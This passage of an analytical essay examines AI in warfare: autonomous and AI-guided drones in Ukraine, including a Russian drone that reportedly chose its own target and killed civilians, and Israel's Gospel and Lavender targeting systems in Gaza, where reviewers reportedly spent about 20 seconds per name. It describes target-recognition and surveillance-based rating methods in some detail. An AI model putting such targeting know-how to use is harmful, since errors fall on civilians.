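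AI-guided drones were rare at first, but their use grew. According to Bondar, Ukraine bought about 10,000 of them in 2024, less than 1 per cent of the first-person-view drones it made that year. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt funded the development of the Bumblebee, a drone that uses AI in the final stage of its attack. Ruzic reports that it had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025 and has flown thousands since. By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone.

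These numbers are easy to confuse with the much larger totals for drones of every kind. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones carry out 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but that total includes drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target.

### From steering to choosing

Visual navigation takes over more of the pilot's work. It replaces satellite positioning, which jammers can also disrupt. The drone finds its position by comparing what its camera records with stored images of the terrain along its route. A person still chooses the destination. Snow, darkness or a stretch of identical fields can make the images harder to match.

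Automatic target recognition searches the picture for certain types of object. A Ukrainian quoted in the Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив»* (Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, 2026) said the AI can pick out a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it before the person has noticed anything. The software is decision support if a pilot has to approve the attack, and part of an autonomous weapon if not.

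An outsider may be unable to tell which of the two happened. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, made a similar point about both sides' command software in *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), an Al Jazeera report republished by Dominican Republic Post. Russia and Ukraine each claim that a person chooses among the options the software presents, but Miron said it was impossible to find out how far that was true.

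In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described the V2U, a small winged Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer made for robotics, and navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. People chose the area and the kinds of target in advance, and the drone then selected a particular object to attack. The agency also found a mobile-phone modem, so an operator may have been able to follow or direct some flights where there was coverage.

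A clearer case came on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Drones of this type that came down in the city had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian experts believe that a person programmed the flight to a particular place, such as the petrol station, and that the drone then picked its final target, probably a propane tank. It never reached a tank because, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a nearby building.

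The reconstruction depends heavily on Ukrainian officials, who showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones but apparently not of the one that killed three people. If it is right, the Molniya was an autonomous weapon, although its choice of target was narrow. Speed had little to do with the design, because a propane tank doesn't move and a human pilot with a working link could have taken as long as necessary to find it. A pilot might also have steered around the building, or stopped the attack on seeing people there.

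Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, but an autonomous attack may have killed people earlier in the war. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* retells drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of ten Ukrainian drones that attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier with no connection to an operator. Crews who later flew over the area found that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones saw would be killed, a far wider permission than the Molniya apparently had. According to the article, his statements are the only evidence that such an attack has killed soldiers.

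| System | What the machine decides | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled drone | How to stay stable in the air | The route, the target and whether to finish the attack |
| Terminal guidance | How to steer to the marked target | Which target to attack |
| Visual navigation | Where the drone is and how to stay on course | The destination |
| Target recognition with approval | Which objects to point out | Whether to attack any of them |
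| V2U, as Ukrainian intelligence describes it | Which object to attack | The search area and the types of target |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | Which object to attack at the destination | The destination and the types of target |

Most attacks in 2026 were still of the kinds in the upper rows of the table. Meduza reported in August that machine vision worked at scale only in the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reported in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield.

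Both armies were nevertheless trying to make their drones more autonomous. Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Fedorov said Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. The Crimea tests are hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian defence ministry's rules, which, according to UNITED24 Media, prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target near the end of an interception.

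Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned the UN General Assembly in September that this could soon change. According to Korrespondent.net's *Зеленский в ООН* (2026), he said that by the next year there could be a real likelihood of AI, and not only people, making decisions on the battlefield, and he wanted peace before then. He was appealing for help to end the war, so the date is better read as a warning than as a technical forecast, but later news was consistent with it. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. Some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, though Kryzhanivska does not specify whether the drones over Kyiv did so.

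### Drones on a cable

Human pilots could keep control of their drones despite jamming by using a fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link. A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of very thin glass cable that unwinds as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable as light, so radio noise can't interfere with them. The picture stays clear behind trees and close to the ground, and the drone emits no radio signal that could reveal it or its pilot. Russian units began to use these drones widely in 2024, and Ukrainian units followed. Kasapoğlu lists them among the weapons that Russia uses against Ukrainian radars, command posts and drone crews.

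The pilot of a fibre-optic drone keeps full control and can abandon an attack in its last second. The design sacrifices carrying capacity and range to keep a person involved, which suggests that slow human reactions were not the main problem. A spool for ten kilometres weighs about a kilogram or more, leaving less capacity for explosives and batteries. The cable can snag or break, and it makes sharp turns riskier. Each drone also occupies a pilot for the whole flight. Terminal guidance avoids the cable's drawbacks but may lock on to the wrong thing, so an army has reason to buy both.

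Operators also continued to control Ukraine's explosive boats, through satellite links. According to Kasapoğlu, human control let Ukraine use the boats sooner than it could have developed and certified a fully autonomous version.

### Where people really are too slow

Air defence fits the older argument better. Russia launched more than 8,000 Shahed-type attack drones and decoys at Ukraine in May 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. According to Kasapoğlu, a Shahed costs $20,000 to $30,000, while a Western missile to shoot it down costs $450,000 to $3.7 million. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones, small, cheap aircraft that ram an attacking drone or explode beside it. UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, says that with AI assistance these interceptors succeed in up to 95 per cent of cases and account for nearly 30 per cent of the aerial targets Ukraine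 destroys.

Russia then sent faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 2,800 of them in August, eight times as many as in June, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*. Kryzhanivska describes a raid on 28 August in which about 70 per cent of the 96 strike drones had jet engines.

Faster targets leave an interceptor pilot less time to react, as an example with rounded, assumed speeds shows. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour can chase a propeller drone flying at 180. The gap closes at 120 kilometres an hour, which gives the pilot 15 seconds over the last 500 metres. The interceptor can't catch a jet drone flying at 450 kilometres an hour from behind, so it has to meet it head-on. The two then approach each other at 750 kilometres an hour and cover the same 500 metres in 2.4 seconds. If the pilot's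 reaction time and the video delay add up to 0.3 seconds, the gap closes by ten metres in that time during the chase and by more than 60 during the head-on attack. Software that reacts within a few hundredths of a second therefore has a large advantage in a head-on attack, even if the radio link is perfect.

Jamming is also a weaker explanation for automating these drones, because they usually fly over Ukrainian-held territory, closer to their own antennas and farther from Russian ground jammers. The shortage of time comes from the enemy's choice of a faster weapon, as the writers from the 2010s expected.

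However, it affects only part of the decision. A jet drone that Ukrainian radar detects 50 kilometres away needs more than six minutes to arrive. A person can use that time to confirm that the object is hostile and approve an attack, then leave the last seconds to the software. Confirming that a target is hostile is also simpler in the air than on the ground, because Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in 2022, although its own aircraft and drones still use them. But if dozens of drones arrive together, people may not be able to approve attacks quickly enough.

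### The race between jammer and drone

The struggle over radio links shows how the two sides compete to adapt faster. One side's drones use a certain frequency, so the other side builds jammers for it. The drone makers move to another frequency, and the enemy buys jammers that cover a wider band. The drone makers then add terminal guidance or a cable, so radio jamming no longer works during the final approach. The defenders have to turn to nets, smoke, decoys and guns, and the drone makers look for ways around those.

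In Ruzic's account, each turn of this cycle takes weeks. The Lancet's Russian manufacturer responds that quickly when crews report a problem with range, explosive power or communications. A Ukrainian government programme called Brave1 gets commercial technology into combat about as fast, and developers work near the front and send updates to units under fire. Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. Ruzic uses the contrast to argue for procurement reform in the United States, but accepts that Ukraine's methods depend on a threat to its survival and that a country at peace could not copy all of them.

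The advantage depends on how quickly each side adapts relative to the other. Suppose that after each change of frequency, Russia needs six weeks to field a jammer that works, and Ukraine then needs two weeks to change again. Ukrainian drones get through for six weeks out of every eight, or 75 per cent of the time. If both sides become twice as fast, the drones get through for three weeks out of every four, which is still 75 per cent. If only Russia speeds up and needs just two weeks, the share falls to half. Two armies can therefore both adapt very quickly without either gaining much, which helps explain why the front has moved so little despite so much innovation.

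Allen and Husain predicted that machines would share skills instantly, but hardware limits this. Although a software update spreads quickly, a drone cannot use it until someone builds and installs a guidance computer.

Autonomy also creates a new weakness, because a drone that works without a link has to carry its instructions into enemy territory. Some of the Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode. The data on the computer that Ukrainian experts recovered was not encrypted, so they could study the terrain images and the types of target in its code. Russian engineers likewise examined captured Bumblebee drones, praised the components and warned that the technology would prove effective.

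### What drove the competition

Competition pushed both armies towards autonomy, as Scharre had predicted. Better jammers made autonomous guidance more valuable, and it worked for either side at a modest price. A country doesn't need to lead in AI to take part in this kind of race. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) argues that Russia managed it despite lagging in advanced AI, because it had invested in narrow military uses. Nvidia's Jetson Orin computer costs only a few hundred dollars, and the company told the New York Times that it does not sell the computer in Russia but cannot track every resale.

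In attacks on ground targets, the two sides raced mainly to overcome jamming and much less to make decisions faster. This race is less automatic than Scharre's spiral because a cable or satellite connection can reduce the pressure to automate, and both armies have bought such equipment on a large scale. Interceptor drones come closer to Scharre's spiral, since Russia's faster drones directly reduced the time Ukrainian pilots had to react.

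The two motives may not stay separate, because an army that has installed computers to defeat jamming can use them for other purposes, such as letting one pilot launch several drones. Pilots are scarce and take time to train, so armies could come to want autonomy even where the link works. McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will push aside human judgements about proportionate force and the safety of civilians. Ukraine requires a person to verify the target, which is easy for a crew while the link holds. Once the link fails, obeying that rule can mean losing the drone and the target, so the rule will be hardest to keep where Russian jamming is strongest.

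## How AI systems sped up the choice of targets in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli military used AI mainly to choose what to bomb. Software helped intelligence officers select buildings and people as targets far faster than they could by hand. Aircraft flew no faster than before, and nobody had to react to an enemy machine within seconds.

Most public knowledge of these systems comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call, its Hebrew-language sister publication. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (+972 Magazine, November 2023) draws on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, who described how the army found buildings to attack. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on accounts from six intelligence officers who had used AI to choose people to kill during the war. All of them spoke anonymously, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much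 of what they said.

### A shortage of targets

The war followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel. In earlier operations in Gaza, the Israeli air force could bomb targets faster than intelligence officers could find them. Officers who served in those operations told +972 Magazine that, at 100 to 200 targets a day, the air force had run out of targets of military value within ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014.

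In 2019 the Israeli army created a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to produce targets faster with AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said the new "machine" produced 100 a day during the 2021 operation.

Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase, but the comparison overstates the machine's effect because it sets ordinary years against a few days of war, when the whole division was at work. Kochavi also did not mention how many of the 100 targets were worth attacking. If the air force still ran short of targets in 2021, as the officers recalled, some of the 100 may not have been worth attacking.

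The number of targets attacked, which +972 Magazine compiled from several sources, rose much less.

| Operation | Targets attacked | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The daily rate in 2023 was roughly two to four times the earlier rates, but the bigger difference was that the army sustained it for five weeks without running out of targets. That depends on how quickly new targets are added. For example, a hypothetical air force that starts with 1,500 approved targets and attacks 150 a day will exhaust its list in about ten days if it adds only 50 a year. If it adds 100 a day, the list lasts 30 days, and if it adds 150 or more a day, the list never runs out. A senior officer told The Jerusalem Post in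 2023 that the army could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. If the account is right, a shortage of approved targets, not aircraft, was limiting the bombing.

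Ben Daniel argues that AI closed this gap. It probably contributed, but nobody has published a count of the targets that came from software. The army bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days and classed 1,329 of them as "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings, which officers hardly need machine learning to find.

### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures for attack. The army first used it in combat in 2021. In its fullest official description of the system, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), the army says the Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests physical objects that are more likely to be linked to an armed group. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post report, lists intercepted communications and satellite footage among the data. For example, an intercepted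 call might place a militant on a certain street, and an old file might give a cousin's address there. Neither record means much alone, but together they could put the cousin's house near the top of an analyst's list.

Human Rights Watch reported in a September 2024 technical assessment of the Israeli tools that the Gospel's recommendations cover tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that Israel bombed power targets to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war do not recognise this category, so each building would have to qualify individually as a military objective.

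Under the army's rules, an analyst must then examine the basis for the suggestion and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A separate operational commander decides whether to strike. However, a former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person looks at every target but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Someone who had worked in the targets division told the magazine that they followed a checklist, had no time to go into depth, and were judged on the number of targets they produced.

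Several kinds of error are likely. The link between a building and a militant may be out of date, because the militant has moved or was only visiting. The link may also be real but trivial. One former official said every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wanted to could turn a high-rise into a target. If so, software that searches for links will find them almost everywhere, and a correct link will be weak evidence that the building is a lawful target. Finally, the link may be correct but the militant may be out when the building is hit. On 10 October 2023 an air strike on an apartment block in the Sheikh Radwan district killed 40 people. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. It is not known whether the Gospel had any part in that strike.

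### Lavender

Lavender identifies people as potential targets, while the Gospel identifies buildings. Abraham's sources said that Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a rating from 1 to 100. The rating estimated how likely the person was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

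Human Rights Watch believes that the method was "positive unlabeled learning". An ordinary classifier learns from labeled examples of both kinds, such as emails that people have marked as spam or genuine. In positive unlabeled learning, the program receives a list of known militants and a much larger group of people whom nobody has labeled. It looks for traits that are more common among the known militants, then searches for those traits in everyone else. Without confirmed civilians to learn from, it may have trouble telling a militant from a civilian with similar traits.

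Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book he published under a pen name. He complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. The traits the book treats as suspicious include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. If Lavender relied on traits like these, the war would have made it less reliable. On 13 October 2023 the army told more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes, and from then on civilians commonly moved often and borrowed phones.

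Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, about 1.6 per cent of the population. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said this was the peak and that the number changed with the score required to mark someone. B. said that superiors "really shouted at us" for more targets, and that officers lowered the required score on days when too few people met it. Lavender then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

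The best-known error rate for Lavender comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that the system had correctly identified a link with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

The figure of 10 per cent is less reliable than it sounds. If the sample had 300 names, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent. The staff also checked for affiliation with Hamas, a looser test than membership of its armed wing. A source who worked with the data scientists said the training data counted some civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". A checker who used the same definition would have missed the mistake.

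The error rate would also have changed whenever officers moved the threshold. Suppose that 10,000 people score above 90 and 500 of them are civilians, an error rate of 5 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds another 10,000 people, who resemble known militants less closely, and 2,500 of them are civilians. The list doubles, but the number of civilians on it rises sixfold, and the overall error rate rises to 15 per cent. These numbers are invented, but lowering the threshold will raise the error rate of any rating system that works at all.

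According to Abraham's sources, the human check on a suspected junior militant amounted to confirming that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, often listening to a recording of the person's voice, and said the job added nothing but "a stamp of approval". The check would catch the error if a militant's wife was using his phone, but not if his brother or son was. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that had passed to another man. Others involved militants' relatives, or residents who shared a name and nickname with a militant.

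### From a name to a bombed house

To bomb the people on its target lists, the air force also needed to know where they were. Surveillance systems had already linked most people in Gaza with a family home, and several programs watched for the moment when a marked person went there. In one program, called "Where's Daddy?", officers entered a list of people, and the software tracked their mobile phones and alerted a targeting officer when one of them seemed to have come home. The officer could then mark the house for bombing. One source told Abraham about adding around 1,200 people to the tracking system in one day, without asking anyone, because the number of attacks had fallen.

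Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool with this function, but not how it works in detail. It also judged phone location too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular place. A cell tower connection gives only a phone's approximate position, and the damage to Gaza's network and power supply made the estimate less accurate. Even a correct alert can go out of date. A militant may come home at ten in the evening and leave at midnight, but B. recalled that the air force would bomb all the marked houses at five in the morning. Abraham found several cases in which the target was not inside when the bomb fell, because nobody had checked again.

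Much less is known about Fire Factory, which plans strikes after others have chosen the targets. Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military’s Use of AI in Gaza*, writes that it was first used in combat in Gaza in 2021 and analysed large amounts of data so that officers could plan air strikes quickly. Such planning generally means matching approved targets with aircraft, bombs and times of attack to produce a proposed plan, which a commander can accept or change. Typical errors would be a bomb too large for the street or a schedule based on old information about who is in the building. A planning system also passes on every mistake in the target list, since a wrong name looks the same as a right one by that stage. Human Rights Watch did not assess Fire Factory, and it is unclear how much the army relied on it after October 2023.

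### Permitted civilian deaths

Before a strike, officers estimate how many civilians it will kill and compare the estimate with the number their commanders allow. This step also relied partly on software. According to a Washington Post report republished by NZ Herald, the programs counted people in an area by combining image recognition on drone footage with smartphone signals. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be related data, which the army had apparently put online by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. An estimate for one building based on such figures could be badly wrong, since most of the population had moved during the war.

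The limits on civilian deaths rose sharply. In 2014, according to the former IDF legal adviser Tal Mimran, the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level target. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the 2023 war it accepted 15 or 20 for a junior militant. B. remembered the limit starting at 15, dropping to five, which made it hard to bomb a house with a whole family in it, and then rising again. NZ Herald cites similar figures of about 15, from soldiers' testimonies collected by the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, and 20, from the New York Times.

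The limits on civilian deaths were far higher for strikes on senior commanders. One source told Abraham that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, on 17 October 2023, even though it knew only roughly where he was. General Peter Gersten, who held a senior post in the US campaign against Islamic State, said the limit in that campaign was typically zero for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden.

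These numbers are upper limits, and a strike could kill fewer people, or more if the estimate was wrong. A fixed limit also saves time, because an officer with a limit of 15 only has to compare the estimated deaths with that number instead of weighing the value of each junior militant against the people in the house.

### The arithmetic of 20 seconds

The reported figures allow a rough estimate of how long a fuller review would have taken. For illustration, the estimate assumes that 20 officers, each working ten hours a day, reviewed all 37,000 names once.

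| Time per name | Total work | Time for 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | about 206 hours | 1 day |
| 5 minutes | about 3,080 hours | 15 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 93 days |

If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, the list wrongly included 3,700 people. The 20-second check would have left nearly all of them there, apart from the women. A half-hour review of each name on the list, if it caught every mistake, would have taken five hours of work for each wrong name removed. The whole review would have taken a team of about 1,850 people one extra day. An army with hundreds of people in its targets division could have done it in a week or two, or reviewed only the names it was about to attack. One of Abraham's sources, who defended the practice, said that a junior militant did not justify the manpower and that the army was willing to accept the margin of error.

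B. also mentioned handling "dozens" of names a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 names take 20 minutes, so checking each target's sex can't have limited the pace. The remaining time presumably went on estimating civilian deaths, choosing bombs and waiting for people to come home.

The 3,700 figure counts names, not deaths. No source has said how many of the marked people the army attacked, and Abraham's sources disagree about how long the practice lasted. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Another source said the tracking list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right, the army stopped bombing most of the people on Lavender's lists at about the time it began adopting those lists wholesale.

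### The army's account and the sources' account

Both sides agree that the Gospel and Lavender exist and that people take part in targeting, but they disagree about what the software produces and how carefully people check its output.

| Question | Israeli military | Anonymous sources | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A database that cross-references existing intelligence | A system that rates people and marks targets | Disputed |
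| Who checks a target? | An analyst examines it independently and an officer approves it | For junior militants, one person for about 20 seconds | Disputed |
| How often is Lavender wrong? | Gives no figure, but says that the tools reduce errors | About 10 per cent in one sample | Unknown beyond that sample |
| Was there a fixed limit on civilian deaths? | Procedures require a separate assessment for each strike | 15 or 20 for each junior militant | Disputed, though other reporting supports similar figures |
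| Does the army track people to their homes? | Not covered in its description of the tools | Yes, with Where's Daddy? and similar programs | Human Rights Watch confirmed a tool with this function |
| How many marked people did the army attack? | No figure | No total | Unknown |

The IDF made its strongest denial in April 2024, in a reply to the Guardian, which had published the Lavender findings alongside +972 Magazine. It said that it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, and that the supposed system was "simply a database". This is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. The officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that learned from lists of known militants and ranked other people by their resemblance to those militants.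 Human Rights Watch concluded that the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

The IDF has also changed how it describes the Gospel. In November 2023 its spokesperson said the system made it possible "to produce targets at a fast pace". By June 2024, the IDF was saying that such tools could not generate targets on their own. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a suggestion becomes a target only when an officer approves it, but the earlier one emphasizes the machine's role far more.

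The IDF's account mostly describes what its procedures require, so it could be accurate even if an officer broke them by approving a name in 20 seconds. But Abraham's sources also said that the army itself gave sweeping approval to use the lists without further checks, which the army denies.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, July 2024) noted that outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the systems, but still concluded that the army's use of AI had been more about speed than accuracy. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned in The National (2024) against jumping to conclusions for the same reason.

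The anonymous accounts are still fairly good evidence. Several of the officers described their own conduct unflatteringly, and they agreed on the main steps, though they differed on details such as whether the limit was 15 or 20. Their accounts are less reliable on totals, because an officer in one targeting room might not know what happened in the others.

### What emerged in 2025 and 2026

Sylvia's 2025 article describes a newer Unit 8200 project, a language model trained on intercepted Arabic conversations, which analysts could query about particular people. The main new evidence on Lavender and the Gospel is *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor that premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026. The title is the army's abbreviation for the civilian deaths it expects from a strike.

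Twenty-four people from the army and the intelligence services speak in Abraham's film with altered faces and voices. Xu (2026), in *被指控“叛国”的以色列导演，拍到了什么？*, summarises their account of how software learned the calling patterns of known Hamas members and then searched tens of thousands of monitored phones for similar patterns. One operation against a single Hamas member was reportedly approved with 500 expected civilian deaths, well above the figures from 2024. The film greatly increases the number of witnesses, but Abraham also wrote the Lavender investigation, so the film is not a fully independent check on that work.

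Israeli ministers condemned the film when almost no one had seen it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, argued that the film misrepresents a system for limiting casualties and questioned whether its witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they described. The second objection is stronger for the high-level approvals than for the work that officers said they did themselves.

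According to the army's response in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, from September 2026, the IDF sometimes sets a formula for the number of civilian deaths it will accept per Hamas official, but never intends it to make approval automatic. The article adds that the air force has diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared near a target. The existence of numerical limits is therefore no longer really in dispute, but it remains unclear whether officers treated them as the start of an assessment or as a substitute for one. The IDF updated its description of the tools in October 2026 and still maintained that neither the Gospel nor Lavender selects targets independently.

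Estimates of the overall destruction have become firmer. Ben Daniel cites a UN satellite analysis that found about 193,000 buildings damaged or destroyed by July 2025, or 78 per cent of structures in Gaza. By February 2026 Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000 in January 2026. These totals cover the whole war and every kind of weapon, so they do not measure the software's effect. Whether AI or the army's policies drove the destruction is still disputed.

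### Neither flash war nor hyperwar

Flash war requires automated systems on both sides, but Hamas had nothing comparable to Lavender. Lavender rated people from records of their calls, contacts and movements, and did not respond to enemy machines. Israeli leaders and commanders also chose to escalate by widening the bombing, and they had days to change their minds.

This was also not hyperwar in the 2017 sense, because people still made the decisions. Israeli officers set the threshold, approved the names, fixed the limits on civilian deaths and ordered the strikes, and pilots dropped the bombs. Human Rights Watch criticises the tools but states that they are not autonomous weapons. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* makes the same point against commentators who had imagined machines killing at will. If the sources are right about the 20 seconds,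 some officers were in the loop in name only, as Scharre had warned. But that resulted from how the army organised the work, not from fighting too fast for people to follow.

The pressure to approve targets quickly came from commanders who wanted more targets each day, and from a policy of treating tens of thousands of low-ranking men as worth an air strike. Unlike the captain of Allen and Husain's destroyer, the officers who approved targets were not under attack. They could have spent half an hour on the file of a suspected junior militant without losing a battle, because the target was his family home, which could not move.

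Allen and Husain's broader account from 2018, which included decision support, fits Gaza more closely. As they predicted, software let an army process far more possible targets, but this did not bring the expected quick victory. After two weeks of bombing, the Israeli commentator Avi Issacharoff wrote that Hamas's military arm did not appear to have suffered significant harm. By 10 November 2023 the air force had attacked 15,000 targets, and the war was still going on the following spring.

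## Whether faster targeting weakens human judgement and restraint

Gaza became central to the debate about speed because of an argument that applies even without autonomous weapons. The argument is that software proposes more targets than people can examine, so reviewers begin to defer to it, which lets more mistakes through and kills more civilians. The officer who formally approves each strike, on this view, no longer controls the outcome. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues similarly that short decision cycles leave little room for deliberation, large numbers of targets prevent careful review, and the authoritative look of AI output encourages people to defer.

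An army partly controls how much time people have to examine targets, because it decides how many reviewers to assign and how soon to attack. Israel's targets division probably had enough staff to review the names Lavender produced far more thoroughly than it reportedly did.

Faster targeting can also produce more mistakes even when analysts do not defer to the software. If analysts working by hand approve 100 targets a week and 5 per cent are wrong, they approve five wrong targets. If software raises the total to 1,000 and halves the error rate, they approve 25. Critics can therefore be right that more innocent people die even if the army is right that its tools lower the error rate.

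A reviewer who approves nearly everything has very little control. But the commander who sets Lavender's threshold still decides roughly how many people go on the list and how many mistakes the army will accept.

### The legal case against speed

In April 2024, the month of the Lavender investigation, the international law scholars Bo and Dorsey gave these worries a legal basis in *The ‘Need’ for Speed*. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to take constant care to spare civilians. Bo and Dorsey argue that an organisation can hardly meet these duties if it judges its staff by how many targets they produce. They quote an Israeli source who said that the army sometimes shelled an area based on a phone's rough location, killing civilians, because finding a more exact location would have taken extra work.

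Bo and Dorsey doubt that speed always helps the attacker. They cite critics who say that the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) suits certain tactical settings, such as combat between aircraft, and transfers badly to cities. A fighter pilot who decides too late may be shot down. When the target is in a crowded neighbourhood, an attacker can use what soldiers call tactical patience, waiting to learn who else is in a building and to find other ways to strike.

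Bo and Dorsey also expect stress and time pressure to make people defer to machines. They expect a long list of targets to lead to more strikes, because people tend to act even when waiting would be better. Incentives could also lead to more strikes. An officer who rejects a real militant may have to explain the decision, but nobody may ever notice that an approved target was a civilian. RUSI notes a claim from the Lavender investigation that the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants, which would have hidden many such mistakes.

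Dorsey and Bo's later article, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), applies the argument to the whole military targeting procedure, from setting objectives to assessing a strike. They dispute the common view that decision-support systems are harmless because they only assist people. The reported Israeli systems helped to identify, select and nominate targets, and they argue that such uses can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The article appears in *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), a volume of the US Naval War College's journal *International Law Studies*.

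An army could argue that it took every "feasible" precaution, since very little checking is feasible in 20 seconds. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects that defence when the army itself deliberately cut the time for verification.

A hurried check may also cover only part of what the law requires. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides verification into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. In Gaza, this would mean deciding which groups the army could lawfully attack, whether a certain man belonged to one, and whether he was in the house. Confirming that the voice on a phone is male does little to establish that the man belongs to such a group, and does not show whether he is in the house.

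Much of this legal case does not depend on whether reviewers trust software too much. An officer who follows an order to spend 20 seconds on a name has not properly verified the target, even if that officer distrusts the software. Experiments can help to show whether software itself makes people less careful.

### What experiments found

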